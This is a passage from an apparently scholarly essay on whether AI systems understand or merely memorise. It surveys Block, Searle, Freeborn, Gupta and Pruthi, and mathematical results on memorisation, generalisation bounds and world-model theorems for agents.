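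Block's opponents could also write the size limit into the definition of intelligence. One proposal, which Block credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block says this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. If a system has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people may fail, since our own thinking may only delay it. If a long enough delay is sufficient, a slimmed-down version of his machine might pass.

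Block also imagines a smaller version, which matters more in practice. It combines a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's, and it might do as well as most people, because people get bored, misread questions and ramble. Arguments about size rule out a machine that has stored every answer, but not one that has stored answers to the few hundred questions on a particular test. Whoever sets the test still has to find questions that the system has no stored answers for.

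Some critics have called language models "blockheads". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reply that this is not literally true. The models do memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Millière and Buckner take more seriously the suspicion that models mostly fill gaps between memorised examples and become unreliable where examples are scarce. Researchers can test for that by giving models inputs far from the memorised examples, though such a test would not expose Block's original machine, because it always has an entry to look up.

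Chollet's criterion does not count Block's machine as a success, because the programmers prepared it for every conversation. But we can only judge this if we know where its list of conversations came from, which we could never learn from its replies.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The machine resembles a suitor who recites love poetry that somebody else is whispering to him. On this view, the source of a speaker's words is part of the speaker's behaviour.

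One of Block's footnotes describes a case that is harder for both Chollet and Ben-Yami, in which the list comes into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers. Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. In this case there is no preparation to point to. Chollet's 2019 formula still gives the machine a score of zero, because the machine contains the whole solution from the start, which makes the generalisation difficulty, *GD*, zero. But this result depends on measuring what the machine contains. Someone who judged by behaviour and history alone would have to accept that the accidental machine understands, or dismiss it as too improbable to worry about.

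### The Chinese Room

A year before Block's paper, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing (*Minds, Brains, and Programs*, 1980). He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for choosing which characters to hand back when he receives others. He doesn't know that the batches contain a story and questions about it, or that the characters he hands back answer the questions as well as a native speaker would. Searle says that he still doesn't understand Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program can't be enough to make a computer understand either.

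Searle argues against what he calls strong AI. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, this is the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands, and his argument depends on the premise that "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics". This premise means that rules for handling symbols by their shape do not give the symbols a meaning.

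Block objects to one crude way of producing good behaviour and thinks that some other symbol-handling systems are intelligent. Searle's objection applies even if the behaviour is perfect, whatever program produces it. The rules in the room could keep track of every character in the story, where each one is and what each is likely to do next. That would be a world model in the strict sense, but Searle would still be following English instructions for handling symbols he doesn't understand. If his argument works, it counts against people who look for world models just as much as against people who test for generalisation. Searle thinks a machine needs causal powers equal to those of the brain to have thoughts that are about anything.

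Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. This answer relies on the intuition that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing he carries out in his head does either. Block warned that intuitions about such cases are too easily manipulated to be trusted on their own. Experiments can't help, because Searle already assumes that all the answers are right and that the program can be whatever we like.

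### Freeborn's four conditions

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026), a philosopher at Northeastern University London, defines understanding in a way that researchers can investigate with experiments. He calls the disputes over memorisation and interpolation "proxy battles" because researchers found "understanding" too vague to study and argued instead about things that were easier to measure. He thinks each dispute captures part of the real question. People who ask whether a system has memorised want to know whether its success depends on accidents of its training sample. People who ask whether it can extrapolate, or succeed outside the range of its examples, want to know whether it has grasped anything that holds more widely.

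But the answers also depend on how interpolation is defined. In a 2021 paper that Freeborn discusses, Randall Balestriero and colleagues counted a prediction as interpolation only if the new case lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that encloses all the examples. When each example consists of more than about a hundred numbers, as a photograph does, new cases almost never fall inside, so nearly all of a network's predictions count as extrapolation. Chollet pointed out that natural data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. He counts predictions along that surface as interpolation, and most of the same predictions then qualify. Freeborn thinks Chollet and Balestriero's group are probably both right.

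He proposes to define understanding directly. It is always understanding of some property *p* of a target system *T*, and an agent *S*, which may be a person or a machine, has it to the extent that *S* meets four conditions:

1. *S* contains a part, *M*, that works as an adequate model of some aspect of *T*.
2. *M* systematically tracks *p* without memorising it.
3. There are bridge principles, meaning stable links between the terms of *M* and the things in *T* that they stand for.
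4. *S* can use *M* to derive *p*, at least approximately.

One of his examples is a physics student who wants to know how many nuclei are left in a decaying sample of barium. Her model is the equation *dN*/*dt* = −*λN*, in which the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei remaining. The bridge principles are that *t* is the time on the laboratory clock, *N* the expected number of nuclei and *λ* a constant she gets from the half-life. Solving the equation gives *N*(*t*) = *N*(0)*e*^(−*λt*), so she can work out that a quarter of the nuclei will be left after two half-lives. If she had memorised the readings from one sample instead, she would also have memorised its random fluctuations, which the next sample would not repeat.

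Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. Freeborn links it to how much a model shortens the description of the data, which he makes precise with a measure called minimum description length. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could list where Mars had been and estimate its positions in between. Kepler could derive those positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of gravity, so each understood more than the one before.

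To check the second condition, Freeborn suggests changing things that should make no difference to *p* and seeing whether the system's answer stays the same. A system that identifies a cat in a photograph should still identify it when the background changes. If *ω* is a situation and *π*(*ω*) is the same situation after an irrelevant change, the system's predictions *p̂*(*S*, *ω*) and *p̂*(*S*, *π*(*ω*)) should be roughly equal. This is a test of behaviour, and defenders of the generalisation criterion could use it too. The first and fourth conditions, by contrast, require the system to contain a model and to use it.

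Freeborn trained two versions of a system on Brahe's observations of Mars. The first learnt a curve that gives the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It reproduced the recorded positions and captured some real regularities, such as Mars's period relative to the Earth. The second had elliptical orbits round the Sun built in and only had to learn the numbers that specify each orbit. For Mars, it estimated a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (how far an orbit departs from a circle) of about 0.096, compared with modern figures of 687 days and about 0.093. Freeborn credits the second version with a richer understanding, though he admits that the ellipses came from Kepler rather than from training. That built-in knowledge would lower the system's score under Chollet's formula.

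Another of his examples reveals a difficulty with the fourth condition. A network learnt to predict a number for each point in space, and the points where its prediction is zero form a surface shaped like a ring doughnut. The network was given no information about holes, yet Freeborn says it understands, in some form, that the surface has exactly one. But a separate program, not the network, extracts the surface and counts its holes. Freeborn describes that program in one place as part of the system and in another as a tool of the investigator. If it is only the investigator's tool, the network has not derived anything about holes and fails the condition. The verdict depends on where we draw the system's boundary, as it does for the Chinese Room.

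### Fractured understanding

Freeborn thinks that today's deep networks often do understand things in his sense, but in pieces. He calls this the fractured understanding hypothesis. His ideal for comparison is a science in which a few principles explain a great deal, as Newton's laws cover both cannonballs and planets. He expects networks to fall short of it in several ways:

- The quantities a network uses internally usually don't match the natural variables of the subject.
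- It tends to rely on many local rules where a few general ones would do.
- A small, irrelevant change to the input can carry it from one local rule to another and change the answer abruptly.
- It may pick up patterns that exist only in the training data.
- It may mix several factors together, so that it can't reuse one without the others.

Freeborn's explanation is that a flexible network can fit its training data in many ways, most of them untidy. Training improves the network in small steps, so it tends to find an untidy solution before a neat one. Once the errors are small, there is little pressure to reorganise the solution. Freeborn cites Beckmann and Queloz, who say language models rely on a mixture of parallel mechanisms.

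The hypothesis is also a reply to Chollet's remark that a language model is "a big parametric curve". Freeborn agrees that networks are literally curve-fitters. A common type divides its inputs into regions and applies a linear rule in each. He argues that this doesn't rule out understanding, because a surface made of flat pieces can still follow a real regularity closely. Millière and Buckner criticise the related inference that because developers trained a model to predict the next word, predicting words is all it does. They call this the redescription fallacy.

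Fractured understanding would explain why the same system can look brilliant on one question and foolish on the next, but the support for it so far is mostly indirect. Freeborn's four worked examples are small networks with well-defined problems, and he presents them mainly as cases where a network did come to understand something. He relies largely on other people's studies for the failures. He sets large language models aside because we would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world. He also allows that networks can escape fracturing under the right conditions, so a single unfractured network wouldn't refute the hypothesis. Testing it properly would require comparing many networks.

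### Dominoes, proofs and atoms

For Freeborn, understanding means having the right kind of model and using it. Gupta and Pruthi deny that a world model is enough for the kind of understanding that people have, though they don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

Their first case, from Douglas Hofstadter's 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop*, is an imaginary computer built from dominoes, each on a spring so that it stands up again shortly after it falls. Chains of dominoes carry signals that can split, join and run in loops, and the network tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone stands 641 dominoes in a row in the "input stretch" and tips over the first. Other parts of the network then test for divisors. If there is a divisor, dominoes fall along a "divisor stretch"; otherwise, they fall along a "prime stretch".

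A number that isn't prime has a prime divisor no bigger than its square root. The square root of 641 is about 25.3, so the only divisors to try are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23. The remainders are 1, 2, 1, 4, 3, 4, 12, 14 and 20. None is zero, so 641 is prime and the dominoes in the divisor stretch stay up.

Now someone asks why one of those dominoes never falls. A world model that tracks every domino can show that its neighbours never fell because their own neighbours didn't. Following the chain back shows only that nothing the first domino set off ever reached this one. This account is correct, but the pattern is explained by the fact that 641 is prime, and Gupta and Pruthi point out that tracking which dominoes are standing will never reveal that.

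The second case is mathematical proof. In 1990 Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 = 4 + 9. Many mathematicians can check that each step is valid and still feel that they don't understand the proof. Henri Poincaré observed that most people also want to know why the steps come in the order they do. A model that treats a proof as a series of states and checks each transition would not explain that order. It also could not identify the key idea, explain why a step was a natural one to try, or outline the strategy. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad associates these abilities, among others, with understanding a proof.

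The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons keep to certain fixed orbits and jump between them. Bohr proposed it to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies, when classical physics predicted a continuous range. In his theory, each frequency corresponds to the energy an electron loses in a particular jump. Karl Popper held that someone who can picture the orbits but doesn't know about the sharp frequencies does not understand the theory as the solution to a problem. This standard is demanding, because a student might calculate the frequencies from the orbits without knowing that Bohr had set out to explain them, and most teachers would say she understood the theory fairly well. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that they chose their cases selectively and that other views of understanding might fit world models better.

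The obvious way to defend world models is to add more states to them, such as "641 is prime", linked to the positions of the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi reply that this would make the idea of a world model trivial. If a state can be anything, including a strategy or a motive, defenders can add one for any piece of understanding that a world model fails to capture. The claim that understanding consists in having a world model would then be circular, because its defenders would have put the understanding into the states by hand.

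That is a good objection to the general claim, but it doesn't apply to every specific one. Suppose researchers predict that a probe will show that a certain network represents whether a number is prime. The probe may find nothing, so their claim has content. But that content comes from the claim about prime numbers, and calling the representation part of a "world model" would add little. Chollet's complaint about video generators was similar.

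### When breadth and internals come apart

The four accounts differ most clearly on systems that have breadth without the relevant internals, or the relevant internals without breadth. The last row of the table shows the result of applying the generalisation criterion.

| | Generalises broadly but lacks the internals | Has the internals but generalises narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Not intelligent if it only searches a huge store; otherwise undecided | Undecided; he argues only that behaviour is not sufficient |
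| Searle | Does not understand without the causal powers of a brain | No program, with or without a world model, is enough |
| Freeborn | Does not understand | Understands what it models, if it uses the model |
| Gupta and Pruthi | May understand by some other means | A world model alone is not human understanding |
| Generalisation criterion | Understands | Understands little or nothing |

Freeborn's account would face an awkward case if a household robot could make coffee in any kitchen but engineers could find no model of kitchens inside it. He would have to say either that the robot doesn't understand kitchens or that the engineers should look again. He would probably say the second, because he accepts almost any internal structure as a model if it tracks the right thing, and success that comes from neither luck nor memory is good evidence of such a structure. But if he always inferred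 a model from broad success, his first condition would never change a verdict about a system that generalises broadly.

The reverse case is a network that represents a board game perfectly, uses that representation to choose its moves and can do nothing else. According to Freeborn, it understands the game, though by the generalisation criterion it has hardly progressed beyond memorisation. These judgements need not reflect any disagreement about the facts, because Freeborn is talking about understanding one property of one thing, while Chollet is rating the system as a whole. If the representation played no part in choosing the network's moves, the network would fail Freeborn's fourth condition, and he would side with Chollet.

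Defenders of the generalisation criterion can answer Block by saying that they are offering a working test, not a definition. Chollet called his distinction "pragmatic", and a working test doesn't have to give the right answer about machines bigger than the universe. Block foresaw this kind of reply and asked why anyone should expect a purely behavioural idea of intelligence to be fruitful in science. Defenders can respond that breadth indicates which systems will cope when circumstances change. But if the criterion is only a test, they can no longer claim to say what understanding is, and if it is a definition, it still has trouble with the machine that arose by accident.

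They can also answer Searle more briefly by saying that if two systems would do equally well at every task anyone could set, nobody choosing between them needs to know whether only one of them grasps meanings. This doesn't refute his argument, but it explains why an engineer might ignore it.

Gupta and Pruthi's cases help the defenders, because a test could reveal most of what the world model lacks in them. Someone who knows that the domino computer tests for primes can say at once that the divisor stretch will stay up for every prime number, and that a machine made of water pipes would give the same results if it carried out the same test. A system that can only simulate dominoes has to run each number separately and would never get through them all. Avigad's criteria for understanding a proof are also abilities that an examiner can test, for example by asking for an outline or the key step.

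Defenders should not rely on test scores alone. Millière and Buckner point out that a system can succeed for the wrong reasons, for instance because the test questions were in its training data, and can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They recommend carefully controlled tests with new material, together with experiments on the system's internal mechanisms. Defenders can accept both, as long as they treat the mechanisms as evidence of how a system will do on untried cases. An engineer who looks inside the full table of sums and the system that carries digits can tell that the table will fail at 1,000 + 1. For defenders, that failure is the reason to look inside, whereas Block would look inside even if the table never failed.

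## Mathematical results on memorising, generalising and internal models

Parts of the dispute have mathematical answers. Theorems about learning show when storing examples helps, and how far success on cases a system has seen guarantees success on others. Theorems about control address whether a system that acts successfully must contain a model of its surroundings. All these theorems rest on assumptions, and much of the disagreement is about whether real systems meet those assumptions.

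### Patterns as shorter descriptions

Minimum description length, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, gives an exact meaning to the idea of finding a pattern. Let *L*(*D*) be the number of bits it takes to write out some data *D* in full. Let *L*(*H*) be the length of a hypothesis *H* about the data, and let *L*(*D* | *H*) be the number of bits it takes to write out the data for someone who already knows *H*, mainly by listing the cases that *H* gets wrong. A learner that arrives at *H* has found a pattern if

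*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*).

A hypothesis that only copies the data is as long as the data, whereas the carrying rule for addition replaces millions of bits of data with just over a thousand.

Shortcuts also pass this test, as with the network that treated a ruler in a photograph as a sign of a malignant skin lesion. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs, half of which show malignant lesions. Writing out the labels takes 1,000 bits. The rule "malignant if there is a ruler" might take 100 bits to state and get 50 photographs wrong. Identifying those 50 takes about 290 more bits, for a total of about 390. A rule about the shape and colour of lesions might take 400 bits and get only ten wrong, for a total of about 490 including the corrections. Both rules compress the labels, but the shortcut compresses them more.

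With 10,000 photographs and the same error rates, the total is about 2,970 bits for the ruler rule and 1,220 bits for the better rule. The ruler rule's total is larger only because it includes a list of the rule's mistakes. If every malignant lesion in the collection had a ruler beside it and no harmless one did, the ruler rule's total would stay smaller however many such photographs the clinic added.

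Freeborn's account of understanding uses this measure but also requires prediction. He counts a pattern as real if some description of it both compresses the data and predicts existing or future data clearly better than chance. The ruler rule meets the prediction requirement too, as long as new photographs come from the same clinic. We can use compression to distinguish a learner that found some regularity from one that only copied, but not to show that the regularity will hold at another clinic.

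### Capacity bounds

In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved bounds on how much worse a system can do on new cases than on its training examples. Roughly, the gap is likely to be small if there are many examples relative to the system's capacity, meaning the variety of rules it could have learnt. They measured capacity by the largest number of cases that the system could label in every possible way. If a system can fit any labels to its training examples, the theory offers no guarantee, because the system would have done well in training even if the labels had followed no pattern.

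For large networks these bounds are too loose to be useful. In one simple version, the test error is at most the training error plus √(*B* ln 2 / 2*N*) and a small term that depends on the desired confidence. Here *N* is the number of examples and *B* is the number of bits that store the network's adjustable settings. A network with a million 32-bit settings has *B* = 32 million, so with 50,000 examples the square-root term is 14.9. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. It is this loose because it has to cover every rule the network could represent, including rules that only store the examples. Yet networks that can store randomly assigned labels still generalise well when the labels are real.

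Newer bounds depend on the rule that training found, or on the training method. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, list several families of them. Some of these bounds again use description length. If someone can compress the trained network to 5,000 bits, using a code chosen before training, *B* falls to 5,000 and the formula gives 0.19. This guarantee is valid but weak, and it covers only new cases from the training distribution. Even a perfect bound of this type would therefore establish only local generalisation.

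### When the best learner has to memorise

Classical theory made memorising look like a fault. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that it is sometimes unavoidable for a learner that wants to do well on new cases. He measures how far a learner has memorised a training example by comparing two probabilities:

memorisation of example *i* = *P*(right on *i* | *i* in the training data) − *P*(right on *i* | *i* left out).

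The difference is close to zero if the learner would get the example right after training on only the other examples, and close to one if it gets the example right only because it was trained on it.

His argument concerns data with a "long tail", in which many categories are rare but together make up a large share of cases. Suppose a learner has to name birds from photographs. Half of all photographs show common species, and the other half are spread evenly over 5,000 rare species, so each rare species appears in one photograph in 10,000. In a training set of 10,000 photographs, about 1,840 of the rare species will appear exactly once. A cautious learner might ignore these single photographs, since any of them could be a fluke or mislabelled. But the same 1,840 species will make up about 18 per cent of future photographs, and the learner will get most of those wrong.

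A learner that stores each single photograph with its label will recognise many rare birds when they turn up again. It will also store some wrongly labelled photographs, because it can't tell them apart from photographs of rare birds. This barely reduces its accuracy, since any one mistake seldom recurs. The argument fails if rare species together make up a negligible share of the birds, or if the learner can infer a rare bird's name from what it knows about common ones.

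Memorisation and generalisation don't exclude each other. If a learner names a new photograph of a rare bird only because it stored one particular training photograph, it has memorised that photograph and also generalised to a case outside its training data. However, Feldman's result is about errors on the training distribution, and storing one photograph of each rare bird doesn't help with a task that nobody foresaw.

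### What counts as interpolation

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun count a new case as interpolation only if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data, and they explain why new cases almost never do. Chollet disagrees that a case has to lie inside the hull to count as interpolation.

The argument relies on an older theorem about points drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the examples unless there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* of them. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples. A picture of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel, and the formula gives about 10¹¹⁵. So many examples are needed because a point is outside the hull if it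 lies beyond all of them in even one direction, and a space with many dimensions has a vast number of directions.

Chollet defines interpolation along the lower-dimensional surface that natural data occupy. This definition and the hull definition can give opposite answers, for example when the data lie on a circle. If a million training points on a circle are joined to their neighbours by straight lines, a new point on the circle lies just outside the resulting polygon, so the hull definition always counts it as extrapolation. Along the circumference, the same point lies between two very close neighbours, so Chollet's definition counts it as interpolation.

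Balestriero and his colleagues had considered curved surfaces. They pointed out that whether new cases fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the surface, not on the surface's own dimension, so new cases can still fall outside the hull of a low-dimensional surface's sampled points. This is correct about hulls, but it doesn't address distance along the surface.

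Neither definition is enough to predict whether a network will get a new case right, because the carrying rule works far outside its examples and gap-filling can fail even between two of them. Chollet also applies his definition to language, but nobody has described the surface on which all meaningful text lies. Unless he says in advance which questions lie off it, his claim is as hard to test as his reply to Patel about unidentified templates.

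### Equal scores, different behaviour

Reizinger and colleagues show that a language model can predict text from the training distribution as well as any model could without this determining how it behaves outside that distribution. Statisticians call a property non-identifiable if even unlimited data can't determine it.

For example, in a small artificial language, every sentence consists of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, such as *aabb*. These sentences obey two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s match, and no *a* follows a *b*. The prompt *abaa* breaks the second rule. A model could still satisfy the first by adding two *b*s, but no sentence in the language begins with *abaa*, so the data do not favour that completion over any other.

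The usual measure of a model's fit has the same blind spot. If *p*(*x*) is the true probability of a sequence *x* and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₓ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)].

The score weights each sequence by how often it actually occurs. Sequences that never occur have no weight, so two models can both get a perfect score of zero and still continue *abaa* in completely different ways.

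Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on this language and gave it rule-breaking prompts eight letters long. Across 20 training runs, it matched the numbers of *a*s and *b*s in an average of 43.7 per cent of cases, compared with none before training. They then trained two more models, adding a signal that encouraged the matching rule on such prompts for one model and discouraged it for the other. All three models reached the same minimal error on ordinary test sentences but differed widely on the rule-breaking prompts. The first model's partial success must therefore have come from its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its architecture and training method rather than the data.

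In real text, however, almost any string of words has some tiny chance of occurring. Reizinger and colleagues cover this case with a second result, about in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. They start from a distribution that supports in-context learning. For any margin of error, however small, they construct a second distribution within that margin that does not support it for sufficiently long prompts. The two differ only on a few sequences that end like such a prompt, where the second distribution swaps the most likely answer with the second most likely. Long prompts of this kind are so rare in the training text that the swap barely affects the fit.

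Their third case matters for Chollet's idea of efficiency. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different settings, and further training on the same data may then improve one faster than the other. Networks that give identical answers to every question may therefore not acquire new skills equally well.

These results show that low error on familiar text is not what makes a model generalise further, so researchers have to test for broad generalisation directly or explain it by studying the biases. They don't show that language models generalise badly beyond their training data, and 43.7 per cent is well above zero.

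### Every good regulator

Another line of work infers what a system must contain from what it achieves. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that successful control requires modelling. If so, they thought, a brain that regulates its owner's survival well would have to form models of its surroundings, and brain scientists would know to look for them.

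In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system produces an event *s*, a regulator responds with *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by the entropy *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*). They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves this minimum always gives the same response to the same event. Its behaviour is therefore a mapping *h* from events to responses, and they call such a regulator a model of the system.

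The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a regulator that keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible sometimes responds to the same event in ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards whichever of those outcomes is already more common would make outcomes more predictable and lower the entropy further, which is impossible. All the responses it uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so a simpler regulator can keep one of them and drop the rest.

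The theorem does not require the regulator to respond differently to different events. Suppose the outcome is *s* + *r*, where *s* is the event and *r* is the regulator's response. A regulator that always responds with −*s* keeps the outcome at zero, and anyone who sees the response can tell what the event was. Now suppose the outcome is *s* × *r*. A regulator that always responds with 0 also keeps the outcome at zero. It is optimal and as simple as possible, so it counts as a "model" of the system under the theorem, although its responses carry no information about the system.

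Conant and Ashby were more careful in the text than in the title. They noted that some optimal regulators are not models, although these are all "unnecessarily complex". They also admitted that "model" has so many definitions that one could make almost any such claim true by adjusting them. In his post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the researcher John Wentworth wrote that the paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

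In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree that the original paper doesn't prove the claim in its title, and they offer a replacement. They count an agent as a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which it and its environment stay within a "good" range for ever, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, and that these beliefs change consistently as the agent senses more.

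This definition covers every good regulator, but the beliefs are part of an interpretation that the observer chooses, and they may be trivial. The regulator that always responds with 0 might have a single unchanging belief, that the system could be in any state. Virgo and colleagues allow such trivial beliefs to account for the simple simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem is more general than the original, but it gives some support to Chollet's impatience with the world-model question, because if every successful regulator has a model, learning that a particular one does tells us very little.

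### General agents and transition probabilities

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more substantial result by requiring the agent to succeed at many goals instead of one. Their environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s*′ with a fixed transition probability *P*ₛₛ′(*a*). The agent sees the current state completely, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of the transition probabilities with bounded error.

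A goal is for the agent to reach some state or take some action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives, and the depth of a combined goal is the number of goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs in the right order or find an engineer and report the fault.

The main assumption is that the agent is competent at all goals up to some depth *n*, meaning that its chance of success at each one is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance any agent could have. With *δ* = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time at any goal where the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time. This limit on the agent's shortfall is called a regret bound. It places no conditions on how the agent works or how it was trained.

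The researchers recover the transition probabilities by offering the agent bets. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a clear restatement and uses an example with five positions in a row, where a move to the left or right sometimes fails and leaves the agent in place. Suppose that a step to the right from the middle succeeds with probability 0.7, and an investigator wants to find this number by watching only the agent's choices. The procedure goes as follows:

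1. The investigator sets a goal with two alternatives. Either the agent opens with a move to the left, and then at most *k* of its next ten attempts at the step must succeed, or it opens with a move to the right, and then more than *k* must succeed.
2. The agent can't influence how many attempts succeed, so all it can do is choose the likelier alternative. Its first move reveals which one it chose.
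3. The investigator repeats this for different values of *k* and notes where the choice switches.

When *k* is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35, so a perfect agent bets on more than six. When *k* is 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it bets on at most seven. Switching here means that the probability of success lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more attempts would narrow this range. An imperfect agent with *δ* = 0.1 may choose the worse bet only if that bet has at least nine-tenths of the better one's chance. The two bets are not that close for either value of *k*, so this agent has to switch at the same point.

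For a deterministic agent, one that always makes the same choice in the same situation, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate *P̂* is at most

|*P̂*ₛₛ′(*a*) − *P*ₛₛ′(*a*)| ≤ √( 2*P*ₛₛ′(*a*)(1 − *P*ₛₛ′(*a*)) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

With *P* = 0.7, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the estimate is off by at most 0.068, and increasing *n* − 1 a hundredfold makes this bound ten times smaller. For a rare event with *P* = 0.01, the same *δ* and *n* allow an error of up to 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. A competent agent may therefore have learned nothing about rare events, including those with serious consequences.

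Agents that plan only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that only needs to be perfect at goals it must reach immediately after its first action. They prove that nobody can estimate the transition probabilities, even roughly, from such an agent's choices. If the agent chooses right over left, then right is more likely to reach the goal, but the agent would make the same choice whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

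They also tested the procedure on agents that did not meet the main assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained did as badly as possible on some goals, so the bound gave no guarantee. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error was lower for agents that could handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, though the evidence comes from one small artificial environment.

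### How much the theorem proves

Richens and colleagues claim to have shown only that the agent's policy, the rule that maps goals and past events to actions, encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A gigantic table that listed the right action for every combination of goal and history would also satisfy the regret bound, and the betting procedure would extract the same probabilities from it, even though the table computes nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a planner from a machine like Block's, which looks up every reply.

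The more demanding definition in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* also requires an internal belief about which state the world might be in and a way of updating that belief as observations arrive. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so the agent has no uncertainty for such a belief to represent.

Cifuentes extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. For random choice he needs *δ* to be less than one half. Some such limit is necessary because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives in a bet will pick the better one half the time, which gives it at least half the best possible chance. The bets have no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right place to make each attempt. It would meet a regret bound of one half on every bet while knowing nothing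 about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues say that even agents with a high failure rate must have learnt an accurate model if they can handle deep enough goals. This claim depends on the agent being deterministic.

Critics have also questioned the breadth that the theorem demands. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any fixed limit below 100 per cent, an imperfect agent's failure rate will reach or exceed it at some depth. Small weaknesses can add up over a long sequence. An agent with 99 per cent of the best possible chance of success at each step has only about 37 per cent of it after 100 steps and less than 1 per cent after 500. The proof covers only deterministic agents that choose actions based on the goal and the current state, without remembering what they have done. Such an agent will struggle with a long list of tasks because it can't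 tell which ones it has finished. The agents in the original theorem may use their whole history, so the result doesn't refute that theorem, but it does cast doubt on using deeper goals to keep making the estimates more accurate.

Lu and colleagues suggest giving up on uniform competence and checking one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in or submitting the checkout form, and do well with a completely wrong picture of pages it never needs. If the agent is competent at bets about one particular transition, with *δ* below one half, they prove that the estimate for that transition is off by at most

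1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)) + *δP*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2*δ*).

For *P* = 0.7, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101, this gives 0.032, about half the error in the original bound. But the second term doesn't shrink as *n* grows, so the original bound is tighter for large *n*. Their algorithm also takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent against it, so investigators can use it only to confirm what they already know about an environment.

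Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the goals in the theorem feel unnatural. A bet on ten attempts, for example, is shorthand for a list of all 1,024 possible patterns of success and failure. They look instead at an agent that collects as much of a single reward as possible, and they consider policies that fix one action for each state. If the environment has *n* states and *m* actions, and every environment is equally likely at the outset, then learning the best policy gives exactly *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, because there are *mⁿ* such policies and by symmetry each is equally likely to be the best.

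In an environment with 20 states and five actions, writing down a policy as a table takes 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, while describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. Even perfect success at one task therefore requires very little knowledge of the world, no more than those 46 bits. The contrast with the result from Richens and colleagues supports the idea that having to perform a wide range of tasks forces an agent to learn about its surroundings.

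### If the theorem applies, and why it may not apply to language models

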